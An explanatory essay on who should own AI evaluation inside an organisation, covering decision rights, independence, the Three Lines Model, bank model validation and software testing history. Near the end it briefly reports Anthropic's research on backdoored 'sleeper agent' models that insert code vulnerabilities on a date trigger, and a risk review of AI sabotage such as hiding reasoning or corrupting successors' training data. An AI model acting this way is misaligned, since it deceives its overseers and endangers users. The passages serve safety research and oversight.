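# Who should own an AI evaluation system inside an organisation

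## What it means to own an evaluation system

An AI evaluation system is the set of tests, monitoring tools, staff and procedures an organisation uses to check how an AI system behaves. Some tests are fixed lists of questions with known answers. In others, people try to provoke the system into misbehaving, a practice called red teaming. Monitoring tools track the system's behaviour once customers use it. Many organisations also use judge models, which are AI models that grade another AI system's outputs, because staff could not read every conversation a busy chatbot has. People have to choose the tests, read the results and pass them on, and the organisation needs rules for what happens after a bad result.

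Organisations use evaluation to measure what a technology can do and what risks it carries, and to improve it from one version to the next. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, described both purposes in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a 2024 workshop. The two purposes call for somewhat different tests. A team improving a chatbot wants tests that it can run after every small change and that help it locate faults. A manager deciding whether to release the chatbot to customers wants a result she can trust, and she has less reason to trust it if the team has spent months tuning the chatbot to that test. In practice, organisations often use the same test for both purposes. People who disagree about who should own evaluation quite often have different purposes in mind.

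### The decision rights

Owning an evaluation system means holding several separate powers over it, called decision rights, much as owning a house includes both the right to live in it and the right to sell it.

A broadband company uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about bills, faults and refunds. A product team built the assistant, and the company rewards the team when the assistant handles more customers without human help. A judge model reads a sample of finished conversations and marks each one as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, following written instructions. The product team wrote those instructions, picks the sample and fixes the judge when it grades badly.

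| Decision right | What its holder decides | Holder at the broadband company |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | How much money and computing time evaluation gets | Head of product, out of the assistant's budget |
| Staffing and appraisal | Who does the evaluating, and what pay and promotion they get | Product team's manager |
| Scope | Which behaviours and risks to test, and which to leave out | Product team |
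| Metrics | What counts as a good or bad result, including the judge's instructions | Product team |
| Release threshold | The result at which a new version may not go out, or may go out only with added safeguards | A risk committee of senior managers |
| Order of improvements | Which faults to fix first, in the assistant and in the evaluation system itself | Product team's manager |
| Access | Who may test the model and read the records of its use | Privacy office, for anyone outside the product team |
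| Reporting and publication | Who sees the results, and in what form | Product team's manager inside the company, communications department outside it |
| Delay or stop | Whether a release waits, or a running system comes down | Chief operating officer |

The product team and its managers hold five of the nine rights outright and share a sixth, so the team is the owner. The other rights still depend on the team. The risk committee fixed a pass mark, but the product team decides how the judge awards marks, and more lenient instructions would make the pass mark easier to reach without changing it. The chief operating officer can stop a release, but she learns whether there is reason to do so from a summary that the product team's manager writes.

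Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued at the National Academies workshop that a company cannot safely treat scope and metrics as technical chores for whoever has the time. She said measurement choices determine what counts as a risk, how severe people judge it to be and how they assess possible remedies. Her colleague Alex Givens gave the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex, but not disability. Givens recalled that when advocates asked why, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. An employer can therefore pass the audit with a tool that treats disabled applicants badly. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said that people evaluating AI tend to measure what is easy to measure, even though the most important things may be harder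 to measure. Budgets also affect what gets measured. Bommasani observed that complex assessments can be expensive and that the insight they yield often depends on how much is spent on them, so a manager who controls only the budget can still limit which tests are run.

Organisations divide the rights differently. In Splunk's *The Eval Engineering Lifecycle and How to Implement It*, a software vendor's guide, data scientists typically build the detectors that catch bad outputs, security teams often set the compliance thresholds, and product teams manage the effect on users. A senior title may carry few rights. In Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026), a research firm's survey, about 48 per cent of respondents said their company has a chief AI officer, but only 4 per cent named that officer as the final decision-maker on major AI investments.

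Practitioners disagree about how far the division should go. Nathan Olson of the advisory firm Baker Tilly, interviewed for IT Brew's *Who owns AI governance (and is it IT)?*, would leave ownership with a cross-departmental group and write a charter that assigns each responsibility to a team. Rohan Sen of the consultancy PwC also wants the group's advice, but would give one senior person, perhaps the chief risk officer, the authority to "break ties". Either arrangement could work for most of the nine rights. Sen's point is hard to dispute for the last one, because the organisation must either release a new version or hold it back, and a charter that lists everyone's duties does not settle disagreements between the legal and product departments.

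### Independence, objectivity and appearance

Arguments about ownership are often about whether an evaluator is "independent", a word people use for three things. Organisational independence concerns who sets the evaluator's work, pay and promotion, and who receives her findings. Objectivity is an unbiased state of mind. The appearance of independence is what a reasonable outsider would conclude about the evaluator after learning about the organisation's arrangements.

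The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international association of people who check companies' controls from the inside, treats independence as a property of a unit and its place in the organisation, and objectivity as a property of a person. Its *Statements of Position* call for safeguards that protect the independence of the internal audit function and support the objectivity of internal auditors.

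An evaluator can be objective without being independent, and vice versa. The engineer who maintains the broadband company's judge model is not independent, because her manager's bonus depends on the assistant's score, but she may still mark the assistant down whenever it deserves it. An analyst in the risk department, whose manager has no stake in the assistant, is independent but may have become biased by sitting through so many product meetings that he now shares the team's optimism.

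Still, independence and objectivity are connected, and the IIA calls independence critical to the audit function's objectivity, authority and credibility. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) relates Arndorfer and Minto's criticism that bank risk staff who lack organisational independence work too close to the people seeking profits and can come to share their appetite for risk. Even an organisation that wants objectivity has a practical reason to write rules about independence, because it can check reporting lines on an organisation chart but cannot inspect a state of mind.

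Appearance matters when someone has to rely on a result they cannot check. Suppose the broadband company assures a regulator that its assistant gives correct advice on refunds. The regulator has good reason to discount a grade that the assistant's own makers awarded, even if the grade is right. The engineer's honesty does not help, because the regulator cannot observe it.

Independent evaluators can still work with others in the organisation. *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (IIA, 2026) says that internal audit should be independent of management so that managers cannot hinder or bias it, but that independence does not mean complete isolation. Auditors may share information and plans with the people they check.

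### The Three Lines Model

Many companies already separate managing risks from checking how they are managed, commonly using the IIA's Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks day to day. The second line is specialists, for instance in risk management or compliance, who support, monitor and challenge the first. Both lines are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which is outside management, checks whether the work of the other two is adequate, and reports to the board of directors.

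Schuett traces the three lines model to the late 1990s or early 2000s but finds its origins obscure. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. The IIA published its version in 2013, revised it in 2020 and replaced it again on 8 July 2026. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the latest revision keeps the core structure and covers accountability and coordination in more detail. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals that Schuett cites, 75 per cent reported that their organisation followed the model.

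Schuett also describes which teams would make up each line in an AI company. Product managers and research leads make up the first line, under executives such as the chief technology officer. The risk management team and the legal and compliance team make up the second, and an internal audit team makes up the third. A team's line depends on its decision rights rather than its name. For example, a legal team that only advises belongs to the second line, but it belongs to the first if the company makes it responsible for ensuring compliance and gives it power to decide.

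A unit that can veto an AI release has decision power, so by Schuett's test it does not fit neatly in the second line. It does not fit in the third line either, because internal audit, according to Mims's summary of the 2026 statement, takes on no management responsibility or decision-making authority. In a company that follows the three-lines model strictly, auditors can tell the board that the release tests are worthless, but only management or the board can hold back the release.

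At the broadband company, the product team is the first line. A second line would review the judge model's instructions and test whether its grades agree with those of experienced customer-service staff. Internal audit would check whether that review happens and whether it finds problems. The company as described has neither a second-line review nor an internal audit of its judge model. Its risk committee looks at the scores but not at how the judge produces them.

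Schuett found no high-quality study of the model's effect on risk, and he treats its popularity as weak evidence at best that it works, since companies may keep it out of habit. Among the criticisms he collects, Davies and Zhivitskaya remark that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Zhivitskaya also argues that the second line may fail to notice that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it, which is directly relevant to evaluation. Schuett thinks the criticisms deserve a serious answer but do not invalidate the model. It is useful here for describing who checks whom, but it does not prove that three layers of checking work better than one.

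### Possible owners and actual ones

There are four main candidates to own an evaluation system. The building team, which develops or deploys the AI system and gains from its success, can run the evaluations itself. A separate evaluation unit inside the organisation can run or review them without reporting to the building team. A function that answers to the board, such as internal audit, can take charge of them. An outside body can run them with its own employees, regardless of who pays.

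Surveys give a rough idea of current practice. They mostly ask about AI governance, a wider job that includes company policy and legal compliance, so a department that leads governance may have little to do with running tests. In spring 2024 the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) lists the departments with primary responsibility for AI governance:

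- privacy, 22 per cent
- legal and compliance, 22 per cent
- IT, 17 per cent
- data governance, 10 per cent
- ethics and compliance, 6 per cent
- security, 5 per cent

The results were very different when PwC (2025) surveyed 310 US business leaders in September and October 2025. Fifty-six per cent said that first-line teams, which PwC defines as IT, engineering, data and AI, lead the work on responsible AI. PwC describes this as a shift towards the people who build the systems. That may be right, but the two surveys also asked different people. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, conceded to AdExchanger that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias", and they are presumably more likely than most to work where the privacy office is in charge. PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports figures closer to the American ones. Data and AI teams lead at 28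 per cent of organisations, IT and engineering at 21 per cent, and legal and compliance at only 12 per cent, while another 28 per cent share the responsibility across departments.

When ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, asked more than 3,400 professionals who bears ultimate responsibility for AI, 20 per cent did not know. Another 28 per cent named the board or executives, 18 per cent the chief information or technology officer, and 13 per cent the chief information security officer. Fifty-six per cent did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Someone in those organisations may well have the right to stop the system, but the staff who would have to act on the order do not know how long it would take.

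Directors seem to worry about clear ownership of AI more than executives do. In a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer, reported in Fortune (2026), 45 per cent of board members ranked clear executive ownership and decision rights among the top three factors in readiness to deploy AI, compared with 22 per cent of senior executives. Peter Thies, a co-author of the survey report, suggested that executives are less concerned because so many are already involved with AI.

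Some evidence supports the directors, but it is thin. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, rates the maturity of responsible-AI practices on a four-level scale. The average score was 2.6 where ownership was clearest, particularly where AI governance specialists or internal audit and ethics teams had it, and 1.8 where no function was clearly accountable. That gap is sizeable, but the score partly measures governance, so a company may earn part of its higher mark simply by having named an owner.

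## The case for leaving evaluation with the building team

Many people who build products on language models think the team that builds a product should also own its tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing products such as coding assistants and customer-service agents, states that "the people closest to product requirements and users are best positioned to define success." Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried several arrangements and got the best results when dedicated teams owned the shared machinery for running tests, while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the test cases and ran the evaluations. Under this arrangement, the product teams decide most of what gets measured.

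The main argument for this arrangement is that the building team knows where its product fails. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude chatbot, it learned that testing only whether the chatbot searches when it should can lead to one that searches for almost everything. The team added questions that Claude should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Someone who had never watched the product misbehave could easily have left those out.

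Tests written by people who don't work on the product can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that in some tasks from METR, an outside evaluator, models were instructed to reach a certain score but passed only if they exceeded it, so models that followed the instruction did worse than models that ignored it. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the marking rejected 96.12 when the answer key had 96.124991, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After those faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive set-up, its score rose to 95 per cent. This example supports using evaluators with inside knowledge, though a score that was wrongly high might not have attracted the same attention.

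Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, argue in hamel.dev's *AI Evals* that it is usually a big mistake to let another company study a product's failures, because the people who see the failures are then not the people who can fix them. They also reject ready-made scores for qualities such as "helpfulness", because an estate agent's AI assistant can score well on these while offering viewings of homes that are not available. Husain and Shankar sell a course on doing this work in-house, so they have a stake in the advice, but the example is fair.

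The building team can also fix faults faster. If an engineer at the broadband company reads a conversation in which the assistant quotes last year's refund deadline, she can correct the deadline that afternoon. An evaluator in another department has to write up the fault, persuade the product team that it is real and wait for the team to schedule a fix.

Leaving evaluation with the building team also keeps that team responsible for finding faults in its own work. A team that expects another department to find them may look less carefully, and may come to regard harmful advice to customers as that department's problem.

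### The working cycle

Husain and Shankar describe a cycle that one team can run from start to finish. At the broadband company it would go roughly as follows.

1. Someone who knows the customers well, perhaps a former refunds adviser, reads complete records of conversations and writes a plain note about whatever went wrong. Husain and Shankar suggest a varied pool of about 100 records. The adviser should read at least 30 without help before an AI model suggests others, because early suggestions could bias her. She should not start from a detailed marking scheme either, since people change their minds about what a good answer is as they read.
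2. The team groups the notes into kinds of failure and counts them. Some failures need no test at all. If nobody ever told the assistant to mention the refund deadline, the team tells it to.
3. The team writes test cases for failures that persist. Where a rule can settle the matter, such as whether a promised refund exists in the billing system, ordinary code does the checking. Where it takes judgement, the team writes instructions for a judge model, with a separate judge for each kind of failure.
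4. The team calibrates each judge. The adviser marks 100 to 200 conversations as pass or fail. A few of them go into the judge's instructions as examples, and the team uses just under half to find and correct disagreements between the judge and the adviser. It sets the rest aside for a single final check, because a judge that someone has adjusted many times against the same conversations may do well on those and badly on new ones.
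5. The team changes the assistant, runs the tests again and goes back to reading fresh conversations. Husain and Shankar have typically seen teams repeat the full review every two to four weeks.

Calibration measures the share of real failures the judge catches and the share of good conversations it correctly passes. If these are 80 and 95 per cent, and 10 in every 1,000 conversations are real failures, the judge will flag eight of the ten failures and about 50 of the 990 good conversations. A distant manager could badly misread those 58 flags, but the team that built the judge would know that most are false alarms.

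Practitioners disagree about whether to write tests for a planned feature before it works. Anthropic recommends it. Husain and Shankar generally advise against it, because a language model can fail in so many ways that nobody can guess the important ones in advance. A guide in Lenny's Newsletter, a publication for product managers, likewise argues that you cannot know what to measure "until you systematically find out how your product ...". If that is right, it is a strong argument against having a separate department write tests from a policy document. Husain and Shankar also report spending 60 to 80 per cent of development time on studying failures and evaluating, and a separate department would have to repeat much of that work to know as much as the building team does.

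### What software companies did with their testers

Software companies had a similar argument about who should test ordinary programs, and in the 2010s several of the largest decided in favour of the building team. Microsoft had created a separate job, probably in the 1990s, for engineers who wrote tests rather than products. Orosz (2023) recalls in *How Big Tech does Quality Assurance (QA)* that Microsoft commonly employed one such tester for every two developers until about 2014. His own team at Skype, which Microsoft owned, had 12 developers and six testers in 2012.

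Orosz does not remember the division between developers and testers fondly. A developer would finish a feature and hand it to a tester, who would find a bug and send it back, and this could repeat many times. Some developers looked down on the testers. Some also thought the testers should write every automated test, even the smallest checks on the developers' own code, which is a small example of the responsibility argument. The testers had spent months on a system for testing the whole product when the developers offered to help, and the two groups finished it together in two weeks.

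Microsoft formally ended its separate tester role in mid-2014 and cut many testing posts in layoffs that July, so cost may have played a part as well as principle. The company's own explanations concern delay and accountability. According to an InfoQ account of its engineering teams, Microsoft merged the roles to reduce delays in handing work between developers and testers. Brian Harry, who ran the group behind a Microsoft service for software developers, complained in Microsoft's *How we approach testing VSTS to enable continuous delivery* (2017) that separate testing had left developers unaccountable and given them little reason to write code that was easy to test. His group's full set of tests took most of a day to run, hours more to interpret, and days or weeks to repair after a legitimate change to the product.

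Harry's group merged the two roles and spent more than two years replacing its tests. By 2017 it was running about 45,300 tests some 450 times a day, and Harry reported that the group was "starting to reap the benefits in improved quality, agility and engineer satisfaction", but he gave no defect counts. The group had also rewritten its tests and changed how it released software, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from the merger.

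In *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net*, Perry (2015) reported two Yahoo executives' claim that the company had fewer errors after it stopped letting engineers hand finished code to another team for checking. Perry did not explain what counted as an error or how Yahoo counted them. A reader of a blog that discussed the article joked that errors had fallen because Yahoo had dismissed the people who counted them, and the article does not rule this out.

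The best figures come from *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016), some of whose authors worked at the two companies. Neither Facebook nor OANDA, a currency-trading firm, had a test team. Developers tested their own code, decided when it was ready and were on call when it broke. Between 2008 and 2014 Facebook's development staff grew twentyfold, yet the number of critical failures stayed almost constant however many updates the company released. On the trend line, 10,000 extra releases in a month were associated with about four more critical failures, 13 more medium ones and 61 more minor ones.

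That is decent evidence that a large web company can do without separate testers. It does not show that Facebook had fewer failures than it would have had with them, because Savor and colleagues did not compare it with a company that kept its testers. Facebook also did not rely on its developers alone. Both companies had a separate release engineering team that rechecked the developers' test results and could reject an update. At Facebook, someone other than the developer who wrote the faulty code usually decided how serious the failure was.

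OANDA's worst failure cost the company a significant amount of money within seconds, and senior managers at first wanted to set up a traditional test team. An investigation then found that the developers' own tests had caught the bug, but people had ignored the warning because the tests raised so many false alarms. The engineers persuaded management to invest in better automated testing instead of a test team. A separate team reading the same unreliable results might have ignored the warning too.

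*The Impact of Test Ownership and Team Structure* (Herzig and Nagappan, 2014) offers a little support for leaving evaluation with the building team. It examined groups of tests for Microsoft's Windows whose individual owners sat in different parts of the company. The further apart the owners were on the organisation chart, the fewer bugs a group of tests found each time it ran, though the correlation with the median distance between owners was a modest −0.38. Groups with scattered owners found more bugs in total, partly because a group that runs more often has more chances to find them. Because the study measured the distance between test owners, the result favours having one team own each group of tests, but it doesn't show whether that should be the building team.

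Some companies and products kept the roles separate. Google (2016) changed the title and duties of one group of test engineers but kept separate roles, arguing that a combined job would come with a "laundry list of responsibilities". Orosz, who welcomed the merger at Skype, thinks that Windows needs a different approach to quality from web services. A web company can release an update to 1 per cent of its users, watch for trouble and withdraw it within minutes. This works when failures show up quickly. If the broadband company's assistant wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the customer may believe it, and nothing will alert the company to the mistake.

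### What a distant evaluator gets told

Economic theory offers another argument for the building team. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a decision-maker who relies on advice from a better-informed person. The adviser can say anything without penalty, the decision-maker cannot check it, and the two want somewhat different things.

Suppose the broadband company must limit the share of refund requests that its assistant may settle without a human. The right limit depends on how reliable the assistant is, and to anyone outside the product team, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The product team knows the right limit but always wants one that is 0.1 higher. A distant evaluation office sets the limit after hearing from the team.

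If the office believed the team's figures, the team would add 0.1 to them. The office would learn to subtract 0.1, the team would add more, and exact figures would soon be useless. The team can still credibly send a vaguer message, but with these numbers it can convey only whether the right share is above or below 0.3. The office then sets the limit in the middle of the range it hears, at 0.15 or 0.65. When the right share is exactly 0.3, the team wants 0.4, which is equally far from both limits. Below 0.3 the team prefers the lower limit and above 0.3 the higher one, so it gains nothing by misreporting. As the two sides' interests move further apart, the messages become less precise, and once the gap reaches 0.25 the team can credibly convey nothing.

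Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) examines whether a decision-maker would do better to delegate the decision. In this example, the office would. If the team sets the limit, it overshoots by 0.1 every time, for an average squared error of 0.01. If the office sets the limit based on the team's report, the average squared error is about 0.031, three times as large. The office's lack of information therefore hurts the company more than the team's bias does. Delegation remains the better choice until the gap between their interests reaches about 0.29. Beyond that, the office should ignore the team and choose the middle of the whole range.

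This makes Zhivitskaya's worry that a second line sees only what the first line chooses to show it somewhat more precise. But it assumes that the office cannot check what it hears. An evaluator who can read the assistant's records and run her own tests is in a much stronger position, so the model may support giving evaluators access rather than giving the team ownership. Dessein's reasoning would also give the team the release decision along with the tests, which is more than most advocates of team-owned testing want. Whether that is wise depends on how far the team's interests differ from the company's, and a large bonus tied to the release could widen that gap considerably.

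### Marking one's own work

The obvious objection to team ownership is that the team would be judging its own work. Microsoft's internal IT department long followed the rule that nobody should test their own code, but reversed it when it merged its developers and testers. Microsoft's *Don't Call My Baby Ugly* told staff who doubted the change, "Let me repeat, test your own code!"

The old rule guarded against blind spots, the mistakes people overlook in work they know too well. Even Orosz, who writes favourably about the merger, reports that testers usually found problems in features the developers considered finished, and that when he later worked alongside testers, they pointed out unusual cases he had not thought of. A team can deal with blind spots and keep ownership by having one member test what another has built.

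A shared interest is harder to deal with. The broadband company rewards its product team as a whole, so a second reviewer from the same team has the same reason to be lenient. Calibrating the judge model does not help much, because it shows only that the judge agrees with the refunds adviser. If her manager wants a high score, the judge may reproduce her leniency. Husain and Shankar advise teams to be wary of chasing high pass rates and suggest that a 70 per cent pass rate may indicate a more useful test, but a team with a launch next week will find that advice hard to follow.

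Interviews with people leading ethics work inside technology companies show how strong such pressures can be. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) conducted them for *Owning Ethics*, when companies were newly hiring for this work. They call these staff "ethics owners", because in corporate usage to own a project is to be responsible for it, often across several divisions. The ethics owners had a remit, but they could not easily change their companies' existing belief in merit, technical solutions and the market. Metcalf and colleagues found the commitment to ethics in tension with these older commitments and at risk of being absorbed by them. An ethics owner who raised a possible harm might be told that good engineers could be trusted to handle it, that a new tool would fix it, or that customers would not pay for the remedy.

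Later interview studies support the same conclusion. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues found practitioners struggling with misaligned incentives and a lack of accountability. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, describes staff who could not get ethics prioritised in companies organised around product launches, and whose concerns were hard to express in the metrics those companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisations also cut these staff off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on, and people who raised problems took a personal risk.

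In these studies, ethics staff often lacked the knowledge and working relationships that a member of the product team normally has, which favours team ownership. But an evaluator inside the team, whose manager is answerable for the launch date, would face at least as much pressure to launch. The studies cover ethics staff rather than testers and rely on what those staff said about their own work, so they cannot show how often product teams soften their tests. They do give reason to doubt that a sense of responsibility will be enough to prevent it.

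### Tests for improvement and tests for release

Defenders of team ownership can accept much of this and still keep most of their position. A team that uses a test to improve its product has good reason to want the test to be hard, because fooling itself with an easy one would mostly waste its own time. Anthropic advises that tests of what a product can do should start with a low pass rate, so that the team has something to work towards. A release test is different because a lenient mark gets the team something it wants. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, the team and the company have nearly the same interests when they choose which fault to investigate, but may have very different ones when they decide whether to launch.

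Facebook's arrangement fits this reply quite well. Developers owned the tests they used every day, while other people could reject an update and usually judged how serious a failure was. The broadband company could similarly leave the daily tests with the product team and have someone else choose and mark a fresh sample of conversations before each release.

The difficulty is that a test the team wrote for its own use can end up helping to decide whether the product is released. Anthropic describes how a test of new abilities can "graduate" once the product passes it reliably, and become a routine check that nothing has got worse. Husain and Shankar suggest reporting a separate pass rate for checks that should block a release.

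## The case for a separate evaluation unit

A company can give release evaluations to people who gain nothing from the launch, so that a product team's own tests don't decide whether its product is released. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, proposed something similar in July 2026. He wants organisations that deploy AI to set up evaluation teams with their own reporting line, much as companies already have quality assurance departments, security red teams and, in banks, departments that check financial models. Members of such a unit still work under the chief executive, but not under the managers whose work they check.

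Narayanan gave four reasons for a separate evaluation unit. Evaluations have become valuable intellectual property, so a company should have people whose main job is to develop them. Evaluation is also harder than most companies realise and can't be an afterthought. It takes an unusual mix of skills, including statistics, careful thinking about risk, and knowledge of AI, the business and its customers. Finally, evaluators who don't share the deploying team's performance targets help the company judge its deployments honestly, because managers under orders to deploy AI and show results can easily make a deployment look better than it is, sometimes without realising it.

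Only the fourth reason requires a separate reporting line. The broadband company could address the first three by adding a statistician and more people like the refunds adviser to the product team, but the team's rewards would still depend on the assistant's success. Narayanan's proposal would give control of the judge model's instructions, the choice of conversations and the release report to a separate unit, for example under the chief risk officer, whose staff would earn the same whatever the assistant scored. He offered no figures on how often companies fool themselves, so the case for separation rests on how plausible it is that the team's rewards would bias its evaluations, and on how well existing separate units have worked.

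### How banks check their models

Banks have the closest thing to a working example of a separate evaluation unit. They use "model" to mean a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A department that earns its money by lending has a reason to prefer a low estimate of that risk.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on these models in April 2011, in a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which passed the guidance on to banks in its district, defines this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit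 Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted the guidance in 2017. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) explains what effective challenge requires:

- incentives, which are stronger when the critics are separate from the developers and when pay and company culture support criticism
- competence, because a critic needs the technical knowledge to follow what the developers did
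- influence, which comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers

A separate reporting line improves evaluators' incentives but does little to give them expertise or authority. An analyst in a broadband company's risk department may have no stake in the company's AI assistant and still be unable to tell whether the judge model's instructions are too lenient. Even if he can tell, the chief operating officer may ignore him.

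Banks call checking a model "validation". Under SR 11-7, validators were generally staff who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers and users could do some of the validation themselves, as long as an independent person reviewed it critically and carried out further checks. This is a sensible answer to much of the case for letting the building team own evaluation, because the bank still benefits from the developers' knowledge.

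The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco describes three parts of validation, all of which would apply to the broadband company's judge model. Validators examine whether the design makes sense, which here would mean whether the judge's instructions describe good refund advice. They monitor the model in use, since a new refund policy could make old instructions wrong. They also compare its outputs with what happened, for instance by checking whether customers later won complaints about advice in conversations the judge had passed. Banks were to review each model at least once a year, including in good times, when risk estimates tend to become too optimistic.

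The regulators did not rely on a model's users to find its faults. The FDIC observes that business managers do question models, but they are less likely to question a result that favours them, and they concentrate on whatever affects their own measured performance or pay. Anthropic's correction of Claude's CORE-Bench score fits this pattern. Even if everyone is honest, most of the errors that remain will favour the people who checked the results.

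Under the 2011 guidance, a validator's refusal to find a model sound was supposed to affect whether and how the bank used it. Until the bank had resolved a model's significant deficiencies, it was not to use the model, or was to use it only under very tight constraints. Control staff were to have the authority to restrict a model's use, and senior managers had to make sure that the bank responded to known limitations, perhaps by adjusting the model's outputs or relying on other methods.

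### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced SR 11-7, which people still cite as the standard for independent model checking (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It also warns of conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them.

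The regulators are now more relaxed about organisational structure. They write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. Validation should generally come before a model's first use, but an urgent business need may justify using the model first, with limits or closer monitoring. The guidance is not enforceable, and the regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

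It also leaves out the systems that most need evaluating here. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, as too new and fast-changing, and announces a plan to ask for information on how banks use them. A bank's customer assistant like the broadband company's would therefore fall outside the guidance, although the regulators still expect the bank's general risk management to cover it in some way.

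The revision weakens the argument from authority for a separate unit, but it gives less evidence about whether separation works. The regulators attributed the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback, advances in modelling and differences between banks. They did not report that independent validators had performed badly, and neither the old guidance nor the new guidance compares losses at banks with and without them.

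British regulators put more weight on the validators' position within the organisation. In *Model risk management principles for banks*, the Prudential Regulation Authority asks that validators have the standing and incentives to report a model's limitations and escalate serious problems promptly. The UK definition of a model also covers methods with qualitative outputs, while the American one covers only those that produce quantitative estimates.

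### Rules for assessors outside banking

Outside banking, the most widely known American guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in 2023. It recommends that regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. A company could do this by borrowing an engineer from another product team for a week, so the framework supports review by someone other than the system's main developers without requiring a separate unit.

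Federal agencies face a firmer rule when they use AI themselves. The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memo, M-25-21, requires them to test "high-impact" AI before deployment in conditions that reflect real use, and to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data. An independent reviewer within the agency must then check the assessment for concerns or gaps, according to *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026). This requirement carried over from the Biden administration's earlier memo.

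The reviewer's job is narrower than a bank validator's. She reviews the assessment, and the memo's requirement for a reviewer does not in itself give her a budget to run her own tests. If the building team chose easy tests, she can point this out only when the document describes them well enough. Ho and colleagues therefore treat independence and resources as the two central problems institutions have yet to solve.

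### Anthropic's internal reviewers

AI developers have begun to set up something similar. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk Evan Hubinger gave in late 2024, describes one such unit, which he led. Anthropic had recently revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risks. The revised policy required internal teams to review two kinds of report and give feedback before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Capabilities reports followed new evaluations of what a model could do, and safeguards reports followed when those abilities called for precautions.

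Hubinger's Alignment Stress-Testing team was responsible for this review. He described the people who run the evaluations and build the safeguards as a first line of defence, and his own team as a "second line of defense" that looks for holes in their work. The label fits the Three Lines Model quite well, because the team leaves the decision to someone else. However, Hubinger did not say whom he reported to or who set his team's pay, so his account does not show whether the team is organisationally independent.

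The team also researches "model organisms", which are AI models deliberately trained to misbehave. The term comes from biology, where researchers might give mice a disease in order to study it. In the team's *Sleeper Agents* work, models inserted vulnerabilities into code when they thought it was the following year, and training them to be helpful, honest and harmless failed to remove the behaviour. Hubinger thinks that if companies learn to make good arguments that an advanced system is safe, model organisms can test those arguments. Otherwise, he sees them as concrete evidence of the danger, which might persuade people to pause.

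### Two reviews of one report

In 2025 Anthropic had its internal review team and METR, an outside evaluator, review the same pilot report, so the internal and external reviews can be compared. The report assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions an AI system takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk from its model Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. Its argument rested partly on three general claims: the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The report then examined nine ways a model might contribute to catastrophe, such as corrupting the training data of its successors.

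*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a 2025 talk by Bowman, the report's lead author, describes how the two reviews worked. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives METR's account in more detail.

| Point of comparison | Alignment Stress-Testing team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship to Anthropic | Employees | Nonprofit with no financial relationship |
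| Evidence | Unredacted report and all the information its authors had | Unredacted report, some internal documents, written answers and interviews |
| Work done | Fact-checking and its own analysis of many results | Fact-checking, a grade for each main claim and a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm |
| What it accepted | That the risk was very low | That the risk was very low |
| What it doubted | Some of the report's framing, according to Bowman | Three significant and nine minor points, none of which changed the conclusion |
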